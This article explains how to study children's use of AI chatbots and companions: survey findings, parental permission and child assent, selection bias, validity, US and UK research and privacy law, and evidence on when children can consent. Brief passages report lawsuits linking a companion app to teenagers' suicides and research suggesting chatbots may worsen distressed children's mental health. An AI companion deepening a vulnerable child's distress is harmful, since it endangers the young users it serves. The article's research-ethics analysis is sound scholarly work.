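# Studying how children interact with conversational AI: consent, recruitment and valid evidence

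## What makes children's use of conversational AI hard to study?

Conversational AI is software that holds a dialogue with a person in text or speech. It includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants, talking toys, tutors and companions. An AI tutor teaches or helps with schoolwork. Students often use Khanmigo, a tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, for step-by-step help when they get stuck. An AI companion offers friendship, emotional support or role-play. On Character.AI, for example, users talked with fictional characters and imitation celebrities, or made up their own. In a presentation on AI companions, Michael Robb called Character.AI the most popular companion platform among teenagers and noted that the company banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teenagers' suicides. By October 2026 the company was bankrupt,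 as Dupré reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026).

Product labels are a poor guide to how children use chatbots, though. A 15-year-old in Texas, interviewed for NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), studies with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and has them write practice test questions. Before a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he and his grade average would be OK. The same chatbot can therefore be both a tutor and something close to a companion, and a researcher who recruits "users of AI companions" would probably miss him.

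Researchers want to know whether conversations with AI help children learn and whether they relieve loneliness or deepen it, but the evidence is still at an early stage. *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth*, an October 2026 research summary from the nonprofit Children and Screens, describes "meaningful risks" in children's attachment to human-like AI and notes that nearly a third of teenagers find talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to people.

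### How many children, and how young

Two American organisations published surveys in October 2026. NPR covered both in one story, but they were separate projects with very different samples.

Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media for families, surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), an article by the nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. If the sample was spread evenly over the nine ages, each percentage comes from only about 135 children and could be off by about eight points in either direction, but the increase with age is too large for that error to explain.

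The Jed Foundation (2026), a youth suicide prevention nonprofit, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. In a July preview, it reported that four in five had used some type of AI. By October, NPR was reporting that 90% had used an AI chatbot.

Private use rises with age too. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, 42% of 9- to 12-year-olds who use AI have asked it for advice about their health or body, compared with 75% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Parents worry most about this kind of use, and children are least likely to mention it in front of them.

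### Who has to agree

Before a child can join a study, the law generally requires **parental permission** (parental consent in everyday speech), which is a parent's or guardian's legal authorisation for the child to take part. Ethics rules usually also require the child's **assent**, which is her own affirmative agreement, though she lacks the legal power to consent. Under the US regulations (eCFR), a child who merely fails to object has not assented. **Dissent** is a refusal or a wish to stop, which a child can express in words or through behaviour, such as pushing a tablet away.

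Researchers have to reach children through **gatekeepers**, each of whom can refuse. These are parents, schools, companies, and the ethics committees that review research before it starts.

An ethics committee's decisions depend largely on whether a study carries more than **minimal risk**, meaning risk no greater than that of ordinary daily life or routine examinations. This threshold is hard to apply to chatbots. If nearly three-quarters of 13-year-olds have already used one, an hour with a chatbot in a classroom looks ordinary, but that will not reassure a committee member who suspects that ordinary use is harmful.

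### An invented 13-year-old

In an invented example, Dana is 13 and joined a companion app at 12 with a false birth year. Most nights she tells one of its characters about a friendship that went wrong. A university team wants to find out whether confiding in a companion makes young teenagers lonelier over a school year. It plans to recruit through schools, give pupils a questionnaire in autumn and spring, and ask for copies of their chat records. An ethics committee has approved the plan, provided that a counsellor follows up with any child who reports thoughts of self-harm.

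A school can exclude its pupils from a study before they hear of it. For example, a principal who has had a bad term with phones might refuse to send out a letter about AI companions under the school's name, which would exclude all 600 of her pupils. Schools that accept also tend to differ from schools that refuse. They may have a counsellor with time to help, or they may have welcomed the study because they were worried about their pupils.

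If the principal agrees to the study, the permission letter goes home in Dana's bag, where it may stay. If her father reads it, he may sign it, decide the subject is unsuitable, or ask Dana whether she uses one of these apps. She has told nobody that she does. This kind of secrecy is common. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which nearly two-thirds of those who had sought mental health advice from chatbots had not told anyone. The letter could therefore lead Dana's father to discover what the researchers promised to keep confidential. Dana can foresee this, so she has a good reason not to give it to him.

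Once the consent letter is signed, a researcher explains the study in class and asks Dana whether she wants to take part. She may say no, or she may agree because everyone else at her table is agreeing. If she agrees, she may then tick "never" beside the question about companion apps, even though she has used one, because her neighbour can see the screen. This is worse for the researchers than a refusal, because they can count refusals but would wrongly record Dana as a child who has never used a companion app.

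An app's age rule can make children's chat records hard to collect. Suppose a research team asks Dana, who is under 18, for her chats with an AI character. The app admits only adults, so her account gives her age as 19. If she shares the records, she has to admit this to an adult, and she may lose the account and the character with it. The team could ask the company for data instead, but the company also has her listed as an adult, so it would leave her out of a dataset of under-18 users and wrongly include her in a dataset of adults.

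Companies are also trying harder to work out users' ages, and the resulting product changes can disrupt a study. OpenAI began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. It planned to enroll all young users automatically, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026). According to Koh's *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (2026), OpenAI's system moves registered users it detects as under 18 onto teen accounts. If the makers of Dana's app did the same in January, she would use one version for half the school year and another for the rest, and the spring questionnaire would not cleanly measure the effect of either.

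How much this distorts the result depends on whether children like Dana drop out at the same rate as everyone else. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 200 of 1,000 thirteen-year-olds confide in a companion. If half of each group joins the study, 100 of its 500 children confide, and the estimate is correct at 20%. Now suppose that 60% of the other children's parents sign and 90% of those children agree, but the rates are 40% and 70% for the children who confide. The study then contains 432 of the others and 56 who confide, and the estimate falls to 11.5%.

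This is **selection bias**, error that arises because those who take part differ from those who do not. Almost the same number of children take part in both cases (500 and 488), so researchers could not detect the problem from the participation rate alone. Recruiting ten times as many children in the same way would produce 11.5% again, but with a smaller margin of error, which would make researchers more confident in the wrong figure. If the unhappiest confiders are the most likely to drop out, the study will also tend to understate any connection between confiding and loneliness.

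Researchers at the Australian National University want to interview 9- to 12-year-olds, especially those who have AI friends or talk to AI about their feelings. A parent or guardian must first fill in an expression of interest, and the child then gives a one-hour online interview in return for a $20 gift card. The university's article about the project notes that parents are sometimes unaware of this kind of use, but a parent who responds to a call for children with AI friends most likely knows already. Children whose parents don't know are therefore unlikely to be interviewed. The interviews could still teach a good deal, since the team wants details of children's experience, not percentages.

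It is hard to fault the ANU team for this, because no responsible researcher would interview a nine-year-old without her parents' knowledge. Throughout the field, the steps that protect children also determine which children researchers hear from. A study can therefore meet every ethical requirement and still reveal little about the children who prompted it. That is also an ethical problem, because the participants gave up time and privacy for knowledge the study did not produce.

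### Three kinds of validity

A finding is valid when the evidence supports it. A study of children and chatbots can fall short of this in three separate ways, and avoiding one does not prevent the others.

**External validity** is how well a study's findings apply to people outside its sample. The Jed Foundation's sample is more than four times the size of Common Sense Media's, but its students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the foundation's own programs, which help schools with mental health and suicide prevention. A district that signs up for such a program may have more distressed pupils than average, or better support for them. Common Sense Media's smaller survey is therefore the better guide to the national share of children who use chatbots. But even a nationally representative sample may misrepresent children who keep an AI companion secret, because pollsters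 can match the population only on traits that a census counts, such as age and region.

**A measure may not capture what it claims to.** A Common Sense Media survey published in June 2026 reported that 86% of American children use AI, and the organization's October figure was 65%. The difference doesn't show that fewer children use AI, because the October figure covers only use in free time and leaves out children who use a chatbot only for school.

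The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports that more than half of middle and high school students use AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. Some of that use may not be for emotional support. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts told NPR that when she is overwhelmed with tasks, she has a chatbot help her put them in order. She could truthfully say she uses AI when she feels overwhelmed, even though she only wanted help organizing her tasks.

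Definitions can also have the opposite effect. In the survey that Robb presented, the researchers told respondents that "AI companions" did not include homework helpers. The boy who asked ChatGPT whether he would be OK would have had to decide for himself whether he had been using a companion or a homework helper.

It is hard to show cause and effect, which is a problem of internal validity. The Jed Foundation found that students who use AI when they are in distress are more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress are more likely to turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who had no part in either survey, thinks early data from other researchers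 suggest that struggling children seek out AI and that the AI may then make things worse. Something else, such as bullying, could also cause both the AI use and the poor mental health.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would recruit several hundred lonely 13-year-olds, randomly assign half to use an unrestricted companion app every day for a year, keep the other half off such apps, and compare the two groups. The result would be very informative, but running the study would be wrong because it would deliberately expose vulnerable children to a product that families have blamed for suicides. A committee might well approve a gentler version, in which children who show no signs of distress, and whose parents agree, use a heavily filtered companion for a few weeks. That study could show cause and effect, but only for a milder product and for children who were never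 the main worry, since it would exclude children like Dana.

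## Whose permission do law and research ethics require?

An ethics committee reviewing the gentler experiment, in which children use a filtered companion for a few weeks, has limited discretion. In the United States, it applies Subpart D, the part of the federal research regulations that covers children. The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute for this kind of study, so committees there rely on guidance and unsettled case law. Privacy laws and a law on school surveys can also apply, and each has its own test for when a parent must agree.

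### The American rules

*Common Rule Subpart D* covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports, including work funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Many universities apply the same rules to all their research, whoever funds it. Under these rules, a child is anyone too young to consent to the study's procedures under the law where the study takes place, which in most American states means anyone under 18.

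Federal rules exempt surveys, interviews and brief harmless experiments with adults from much of the approval process. Subpart D of those rules removes nearly all of these exemptions for children. They still cover educational tests, and observing children in public if the researchers do not join in. A team therefore doesn't need full approval to ask 1,000 adults how often they confide in a chatbot, but it needs an ethics committee's approval to ask 13-year-olds the same questions.

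The exemption for ordinary teaching practice in schools still covers children, so a comparison of two ways of using an AI tutor might qualify. The exemption for existing records also covers children if, for example, researchers record nothing that identifies anyone. Homework help and anonymous logs are therefore easier to study than a child's own account of her AI companion.

Everything else must fit one of four categories.

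| Risk to the child | What the committee must find | Parents who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal (§46.404) | Adequate plans for seeking the child's assent and a parent's permission | One can be enough |
| More than minimal, with a prospect of direct benefit to that child (§46.405) | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as the available alternatives offer | One can be enough |
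| A minor increase over minimal, with no direct benefit (§46.406) | The experience is comparable to those in the child's actual or expected life, and the study will probably yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Both |
| Anything else (§46.407) | The study could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and the Secretary of HHS approves it after consulting experts and the public | Both |

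Where both parents must agree, one is enough if the other has died, is unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or if only one has legal responsibility for the child. Children in state care can join research in the two categories without direct benefit only if the study concerns their status as wards or takes place somewhere, such as a school, where most participants are not wards. Each child who joins under these rules also needs an independent advocate. A team with a small budget may well leave foster children out, although some are probably among the loneliest children it could recruit.

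An ethics committee assesses the risk that comes from the research. Dana was already using her companion app before the study, so the committee could decide that the study carries minimal risk as long as the researchers keep her chat records safe, even if every member believes the app is bad for her. If an experiment gives the app to a child who did not have it, the researchers cause the exposure, so the app's risks count too.

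Permission means a parent's agreement, so silence is not enough. American researchers generally need the committee to waive the permission requirement if they want to use **opt-out permission**, where a child may take part unless a parent says no. They don't need a waiver for **opt-in permission**, where a child takes part only if a parent says yes.

Subpart D sets no age for assent. The committee judges whether the children are capable of it from their ages, maturity and psychological state, either for the whole group or child by child. The committee must therefore decide how much children understand at each age, which is an empirical question. Researchers can go ahead without assent if the children's capability is too limited, or if the study offers an important direct benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere. A committee can also waive assent on the same grounds that would let it waive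 an adult's consent.

A committee can **waive parental permission** in two ways. The first is the general waiver that also exists for adults, mainly for minimal-risk research that would be impracticable otherwise. The second, in §46.408(c), is specific to children. A committee can use it when a parent's permission "is not a reasonable requirement to protect the subjects", for example with neglected or abused children. The researchers must then put another protection in place, and the waiver must not conflict with federal, state or local law.

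Dana's wish to keep her app secret is far from the regulation's example of neglect or abuse, but the case of a child whose father would hit her for using it is much closer. Whether a waiver is justified in cases between these is as much an ethical dispute as a legal one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, did not adopt this second route, according to pharmaphorum's *Parental permission, child assent, and adolescent autonomy in clinical research*. A developer testing a chatbot as a treatment for depression therefore could not rely on §46.408(c) if the FDA regulated the chatbot as a medical device.

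### Why healthy but lonely teenagers fit badly

Suppose a committee decides that giving an AI companion to lonely 13-year-olds carries slightly more than minimal risk. The team could argue that the companion might benefit the children directly by relieving their loneliness. A team that suspects the companion does harm would find this argument much harder to make, although that team may be asking the more urgent question. Even a team that expects the companion to help must show that its balance of benefit and risk is at least as good as that of the alternatives, such as a lunchtime club or time with a school counsellor.

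If the study offers no direct benefit, it has to be about the children's "disorder or condition". These teenagers are healthy, but Subpart D does not define "condition", and a committee could reasonably decide that lasting loneliness is one, since the word need not mean an illness. If loneliness counts, though, it is hard to see why shyness or boredom would not, and the requirement would then exclude very little. Even the wider reading would not cover a study that gives the app to children who are not lonely for comparison, since they do not have the condition.

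The same category requires the study's experiences to be comparable to those in the child's actual or expected life. A 13-year-old who already talks to a chatbot every night would easily meet this requirement, but one whose parents have kept her away from chatbots might not. The committee's decisions would then skew the sample towards existing users, and researchers could learn little from the study about what happens when a child first gets a companion chatbot.

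The remaining option is approval by the Secretary of HHS, who must consult a panel of experts and allow public comment before deciding. Few teams are likely to go through this for a four-week study. They are more likely to run the gentler experiment instead, or to recruit teenagers with a diagnosis such as depression, who clearly have a disorder but may respond to a companion differently from teenagers who are only lonely.

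### Gillick competence and British practice

UK law bars anyone under 16 from consenting to a medicine trial. For other health and social care research, England, Wales and Northern Ireland have no statute on a child's right to consent, according to *HRA guidance on research involving children*, updated in July 2026. The Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees ethical review of health research in the National Health Service.

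Committees have filled this gap with an idea from medical treatment. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority*, the House of Lords held in 1985 that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to understand fully what a doctor proposes. Lawyers and doctors call such a child **Gillick competent**. Competence depends on the decision as well as the child. The HRA's standing guidance, *Research involving children*, links it to how complex the research is and how well researchers explain it, so a 14-year-old might be competent to agree to a ten-minute questionnaire but not to a study that keeps a year of her chats.

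In July 2025 a Court of Appeal judgment in a case unrelated to research put this practice in doubt. *Re S (Wardship: Removal to Ghana)* (2025) limited the legal effect of *Gillick* to consent to medical treatment. The case concerned a boy, 14 by the time of the judgment, whose parents feared he was being drawn into gangs. They took him to Ghana and left him in a boarding school there, and he went to court in England to be brought home.

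In *Gillick competence*, a 2025 article for psychologists, Lewis concludes that researchers in England and Wales now need a parent's consent for everyone under 18. He argues that under the Children Act 1989 parents decide for their children unless the law makes an exception, and that the existing exceptions concern treatment. The Health Research Authority disagrees. It holds that the judgment did not mention research or make the Gillick approach unlawful in research, so researchers should keep following the Authority's guidance.

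The HRA's reading of the judgment is better. A ruling that *Gillick* does not extend beyond treatment removes the main authority for letting a 14-year-old consent to research alone, but it does not establish that her consent is invalid. Lewis's claim that research is by definition non-therapeutic is also too broad, since some trials offer patients a treatment. His practical warning is still sound, because a university sued by a father whose daughter had joined a companion study on her own signature would have no precedent to rely on.

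Sources disagree about how the law on consent to research applies at 16 and 17. The Health Research Authority (HRA) relies on the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which presumes that people aged 16 and over in England and Wales can make their own decisions, including about research. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Gillick is not a universal test*, a legal commentary, argues that the Act covers 16- and 17-year-olds only where a statute provides for this. In Scotland, Lewis reads statute as letting 16-year-olds, and younger children with enough understanding, consent to research, whereas the HRA finds no Scottish provision specific to research outside medicine trials and refers researchers to general principles of children's law.

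Universities mostly avoid the problem by asking parents anyway. *Research with children and young people* (2020), from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, calls it good practice to obtain a parent's consent as well as the child's for children under 16. The University of Sussex's *Guidance for Conducting Research with Children* makes opt-in parental permission the default for everyone under 18 in schools, and requires it whenever a study might cause even brief discomfort or worry parents. The head teacher must also agree, but this does not replace parents' permission, and Sussex's committee can insist on opt-in even if the school prefers opt-out.

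The University of Oxford's *Non-invasive methods with children as participants in institutional and non-institutional settings* allows opt-out permission under conditions such as the topic being unlikely to be contentious. It reports complaints from parents whose children took part after no form came back, probably because the letter never reached home. Oxford also lets many 16- and 17-year-olds consent for themselves in low-risk studies, though their parents still receive an information sheet. The ethics committee at King's College London now accepts opt-out permission for some studies of under-16s if researchers justify it strongly, according to Roar's *New King's rules allow some research on under-18s without 'opt-in' from parents*. King's does not let parents override the decisions of 16- and 17-year-olds.

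A 16-year-old who confides in an AI companion without her parents' knowledge could therefore join a study at King's, but a school-based study from Sussex would normally need her parents' agreement. Two surveys with identical questions could reach different teenagers because different universities ran them.

### Other European countries and the international codes

The age at which a young person can consent to research without a parent varies across Europe. Under Swedish law, a 15-year-old who understands a study can consent to it. Dutch law on medical research sets the age at 16 and requires both the child and the parents to agree if the child is 12 to 15. A team that compared 15-year-olds in the two countries might find more secret use of AI companions in Sweden only because Dutch parents had kept some children out of the study.

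International codes differ on how much risk a child may take for other people's benefit. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in 2024, covers medical research. It allows people who cannot consent to take part only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or carries minimal risk and minimal burden. Researchers must seek assent from those able to give it, and should respect dissent.

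The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) allows slightly more risk in its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016). Its general limit for research that doesn't benefit the child is also minimal risk, but a committee may permit a minor increase if the study has compelling social value and cannot be done in adults, even if the child has no disorder. CIOMS requires the child's assent and the written permission of at least one parent, and researchers must generally respect a child's refusal. It also allows parental permission to be waived where a parent's knowledge of the topic could expose the child to intimidation or physical harm.

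A study of AI companions in healthy teenagers, with slightly more than minimal risk and no expected benefit, would fail under the Declaration of Helsinki but might pass under the CIOMS guidelines. In the United States, it would need approval from the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Helsinki and CIOMS are not law on their own, but they carry weight because ethics committees, funders and journals use them.

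### Consent to research is separate from consent to use data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after Brexit, governs what organisations do with personal data. Its Article 8, which GDPR.eu reproduces as *Conditions applicable to child's consent in relation to information society services*, applies only when an organisation relies on consent as its legal basis for using the data and offers an online service directly to a child. In that case, a child of 16 or over can consent, and a parent must give or authorise consent for a younger one. Countries may lower the age to 13. Article 8 is therefore not a general requirement for a parent's signature in research with children, although people often cite it as one.

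*Child's consent in relation to information society services* (2018), a section of the UK's Data Protection Act, sets the age at which children can consent to online services processing their data at 13, and exempts preventive and counselling services. Sweden also chose 13 for online services, but requires young people to be 15 before they can consent to research on their own.

Article 8 therefore does not apply to a paper questionnaire in a classroom or an interview at home. Nor does it oblige an online service to rely on consent, as *What are the rules about an ISS and consent* explains in guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator. British universities usually rely instead on the public task legal basis, which covers research in the public interest. They need a further legal ground to use health data, which would include answers about self-harm.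 A parent's signature on a research form normally meets an ethical requirement and is not the university's legal basis for using the data.

University guidance tends to be unclear about this. Edge Hill University tells its researchers that under Article 8, children aged 13 and over can consent to the use of their data, but leaves out both conditions. The University of Oxford requires opt-in permission whenever a study uses personal data from children under 13. From age 13, it accepts opt-out permission if the young person agrees. Oxford's rule is ethically defensible, but it goes well beyond Article 8.

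Article 8 would matter if a research team released its own chatbot for children to sign up to and relied on the children's consent to use their data. Even then, a British 13-year-old could give that consent without her parents, though the ethics committee would almost certainly involve them.

COPPA, the American children's privacy law, applies only to commercial online services that target children or actually know that they are collecting a child's personal information. The current regulation, in the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, defines a child as someone under 13. Before collecting that information, a service must obtain verifiable consent from a parent, for example through a signed form, a card payment or a video call with trained staff. The rule does not cover nonprofits that are exempt from the Federal Trade Commission Act, or researchers who collect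 data on paper. It also does not require the child's assent, so a company can comply without asking whether the child wants to take part in research.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the regulation, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, which matters for voice assistants and talking toys. A parent can also let a company use a child's data without letting it disclose the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A toy company that wanted to give a university identifiable recordings of eight-year-olds for an outside study would normally need separate parental consent for that disclosure. The Commission also proposed rules on schools and educational technology, but held them back to avoid conflict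 with planned changes to student-records rules.

The third law is the **Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment** (PPRA), which covers surveys in American schools. It protects eight topics, including mental or psychological problems, sexual behaviour and criticism of close family members. The statute, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *Protection of pupil rights*, refers to "prior written consent of the parent". According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA)* (2020), this consent is necessary only if pupils are required to answer and the survey is part of a programme that the department funds.

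For other surveys on these topics, a school district that receives department money must notify parents directly and let them opt their children out. Parents can also ask to see the questions beforehand. The law does not cover private schools with no such funding, or surveys that reach teenagers through their phones at home.

### One study under both sets of rules

In an invented example, a university team recruits 120 pupils aged 13 and 14 through public schools. All score high on a loneliness questionnaire, and none has a diagnosis. Half use a heavily filtered commercial companion chatbot at home for 20 minutes a day over four weeks, and the rest carry on as before. Every week in school, all the pupils answer a questionnaire that includes a question about self-harm. The company gives the team the chat records.

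In the United States, with an NIH grant:

1. Subpart D applies, because NIH is part of HHS and the pupils are under 18.
2. No exemption fits, because the team surveys children and changes what they do.
3. The committee assesses each procedure. The questionnaires are probably minimal risk if a counsellor follows up on answers about self-harm, and the chat records may be if the team stores them securely. The companion is the hard part. Twenty filtered minutes a day could pass as ordinary life at this age, but the team chose these pupils because they are lonely, and it takes the companion away after four weeks.
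4. If the committee judges the companion minimal risk, the team needs one parent's permission and each pupil's assent.
5. If the committee judges it riskier, the team must show a direct benefit that compares well with the alternatives. Failing that, it must persuade the committee that loneliness is a condition, that the extra risk is minor and that the study meets the other tests in that category, and then obtain both parents' permission. If it cannot, only the Secretary of HHS can approve the study.
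6. Under PPRA, parents need only notice and a chance to opt out, since answering is voluntary and the Department of Education is not paying. Subpart D is stricter, so the team still collects signatures unless the committee grants a waiver.
7. COPPA does not apply at 13 and 14. If the team added 12-year-olds, the company would need their parents' verifiable consent, with a separate consent for sharing chats unless the sharing was integral to the service.

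In England, with the same design:

1. The study tests no medicine and recruits no NHS patients, so the team applies to its university's ethics committee, and no statute settles who must consent.
2. At Oxford the study falls outside the standard procedure, partly because it takes place in private homes, and needs a full application. At Sussex it needs opt-in permission, since it might distress pupils or worry their parents.
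3. The committee weighs risk against value without a closed list of categories, and it does not have to ask whether loneliness is a disorder. If it follows CIOMS, it can accept slightly more than minimal risk for a compelling reason.
4. In practice a parent and the pupil both agree. A committee could in theory accept a competent 14-year-old's consent alone, but this study would be a poor place to test the law.
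5. The university identifies its legal basis for using the data, probably public task, and a further ground for the health data. Article 8 does not govern the university's use of the data unless the university itself offers the companion to pupils as an online service and relies on their consent.

On risk alone, the English committee could approve a study that the American committee would have to refer to the federal government. In either country, the study would still include only pupils whose parents had agreed.

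The requirements change if the company runs the experiment itself. Suppose it uses its own money to give half of its 13- and 14-year-old American users a warmer, more talkative companion for four weeks, and compares how often the two groups return. Subpart D does not apply without HHS support, COPPA does not cover users of that age, and PPRA does not apply because no school is involved. State laws and the company's own terms might restrict the test, but none of these three federal rules would require a committee's approval, a parent's permission or the teenagers' assent.

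In the UK, the company would have to follow data-protection law, which includes a duty to assess risks before offering an online service to children, but it would not need a research ethics committee's approval for an ordinary product test. Campaign groups in the United States have similar freedom. A nonprofit that used donors' money to survey teenagers at home would be outside Subpart D, and its permission procedures would depend on its own standards and those of the survey firm it hired.

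## At what age can a child understand what taking part means?

American ethics committees must judge whether children are capable of assent, and Gillick competence in Britain depends on how well a child understands the decision. Neither rule includes a method for assessing a child's ability. The best-known method comes from work with adults, where doctors need to judge whether a patient with dementia or schizophrenia can consent to join a trial. It treats **decision-making capacity** as four separate abilities.

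Dana, the invented 13-year-old who confides in a companion app, has *understanding* if she can explain that researchers will give her a questionnaire twice and want copies of her chats. She has *appreciation* if she applies those facts to herself and realises that a stranger will read what she wrote about her friend. She shows *reasoning* if she compares what would happen if she joined with what would happen if she refused. Finally, she has to *express a choice*. A child with enough of these abilities for the decision at hand is competent to make it.

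In 2001 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso turned the four abilities into an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR). In 15 to 20 minutes, the interviewer explains selected parts of the actual study, asks standard questions about them and rates the answers. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2012) lists the maximum scores as 8 points for reasoning, 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation and 2 for expressing a choice. The adult version has no total score or pass mark. A serious weakness in any one ability can be enough for a clinician to judge the person incompetent.

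Irma Hein, a researcher in child psychiatry in Amsterdam, and her colleagues adapted the interview for children. They simplified the language and used picture cards for unfamiliar procedures, since a young child may struggle to read and listen at the same time. They also added questions about what the child's parents and friends would think of the child taking part.

### The Dutch study

The team then tested the interview on real decisions about joining research. Between 2012 and 2014, in hospitals in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, they approached patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for one of ten randomised trials or three observational studies. Of 209 eligible patients, 161 took part, and their average age was 10.6.

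No gold standard exists for a child's competence, so the team built one from expert judgement. Under the protocol, a clinician held the usual consent conversation on camera and noted whether the child seemed competent. Two experts (child psychiatrists, psychologists or ethicists) watched the video and made their own judgements, and the three settled any disagreement by discussion. Within 48 hours, a different interviewer gave the child the MacCAT-CR. Three raters scored it, and the child counted as competent if at least two of them judged them competent.

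The main results are in Hein, Troost and colleagues' *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR)* (2014). The experts judged 54 children incompetent, while 61 scored as incompetent on the interview. The interview scores agreed fairly well with the experts' judgments. A randomly chosen child whom the experts judged competent would score higher than a randomly chosen child whom they judged incompetent about 78% of the time. Scores for the four abilities also rose and fell together, so the team could use a single total with a cutoff, which the adult version does not allow.

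Age predicted the result of the interview even better, with a corresponding figure of 90%. Children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, those older than 11.2 probably were, and the best single cutoff was 10.4.

The paper reports 90% specificity for the upper limit of 11.2 years. This means that about 90% of the children judged incompetent in the interview were younger than 11.2, not that 90% of children over 11.2 are competent. The dividing line at 10.4 had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 84%, and 100 children were judged competent and 61 incompetent. Accepting everyone over 10.4 would therefore have included about 81 competent children and 10 incompetent ones. It would also have excluded 19 competent children, more than a quarter of those below the line.

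*Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015) examines what else was linked to competence in the same 161 patients. Age accounted for about 56% of the variation in competence and IQ for another 13%. Sex, ethnicity, parents' education and experience of illness added almost nothing. The risk of the study also added almost nothing, but only 16 children faced a decision rated as possibly risky, too few to establish whether risk matters.

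Parents judged more children competent than the experts did. Of 60 children assessed as incompetent in the interview, parents thought 33 could make a well-considered decision. A parent who tells a researcher that their nine-year-old understands the study may well be wrong.

### How far the age limits can be trusted

Every child in the study was a patient, and most were deciding about a trial connected to their treatment, with a doctor explaining it. A healthy 11-year-old who hears about a chatbot study in a noisy classroom has less reason to concentrate and nobody responsible for making sure she understands. It is somewhat reassuring that children who had been ill for a long time did no better than newly ill ones, but the study did not compare either group with healthy children.

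In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) chose the age limits and measured their accuracy on the same children, which usually makes a cutoff look more accurate than it is. They name a test on new data as the next step. The raters could also see from the videos roughly how old each child was, and Dutch law presumes competence from age 12. If they gave older-looking children the benefit of the doubt, age would predict competence partly because the raters expected it to.

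The philosopher Louis Charland makes the deeper objection that the MacCAT interviews mostly measure rational argument and neglect emotions and values. A patient with a psychiatric disorder can reason well from values that the disorder has distorted. Children's values may simply change, so a child could pass the interview and later regret a decision that made sense to her at 11. Hein and colleagues reply that the experts would probably have noticed immature values, but this is not very convincing because the experts were applying the same four criteria. Appelbaum agrees that emotions help people process information, but he wants proof that interviewers can measure emotional capacity before anyone makes it a requirement.

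The age limits also apply only to calm decisions. A child deciding about a study usually has time to think and to talk to her parents. Psychologists call thinking in these conditions "cold", and thinking while upset, excited or under pressure "hot". Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues (2017), in *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents*, conclude that children can have all four abilities by 12, but that this is also when adolescence begins. At that point the brain's reward system becomes more responsive, while self-control develops strongly until 18 and keeps improving after that.

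They illustrate this with Elsa, a girl with diabetes who understood at 10 how to adjust her own insulin pump. When she moved to secondary school at 12, she hid her illness from her friends and stopped measuring her blood sugar at school. At 14 she was in intensive care. She would probably have passed an interview about diabetes throughout those years.

Dana has a similar problem. She may calmly agree in September to share her chats, but she has not yet written most of them. They will include whatever she types late at night in January after an argument, and an interview in September can't measure how well she foresees that. A request for only the chats that already exist would be easier for her to understand.

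### Older and newer evidence

Earlier studies put the age of understanding anywhere from 5 to 14, largely because they asked about different things. *Child's assent in research* (Waligora, Dranseika and Piasecki, 2014) compares seven of them. Weithorn and Campbell (1982) questioned 96 people aged 9 to 21 about medical treatment, such as what happens if someone on insulin misses an injection. They concluded that 9-year-olds could "participate meaningfully" in decisions about their own care. Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues cite the same study among those that found 14- and 15-year-olds as competent as adults. The two findings are compatible because taking part meaningfully requires less competence than deciding alone.

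Nancy Ondrusek and colleagues (1998) reported less encouraging results from 18 healthy children and teenagers, aged 5 to 18, who were joining a real study that offered them no medical benefit. Children under 9 understood most aspects of the study poorly or not at all. The sample was small, but healthy children resemble the likely participants in AI research much more closely than patients do.

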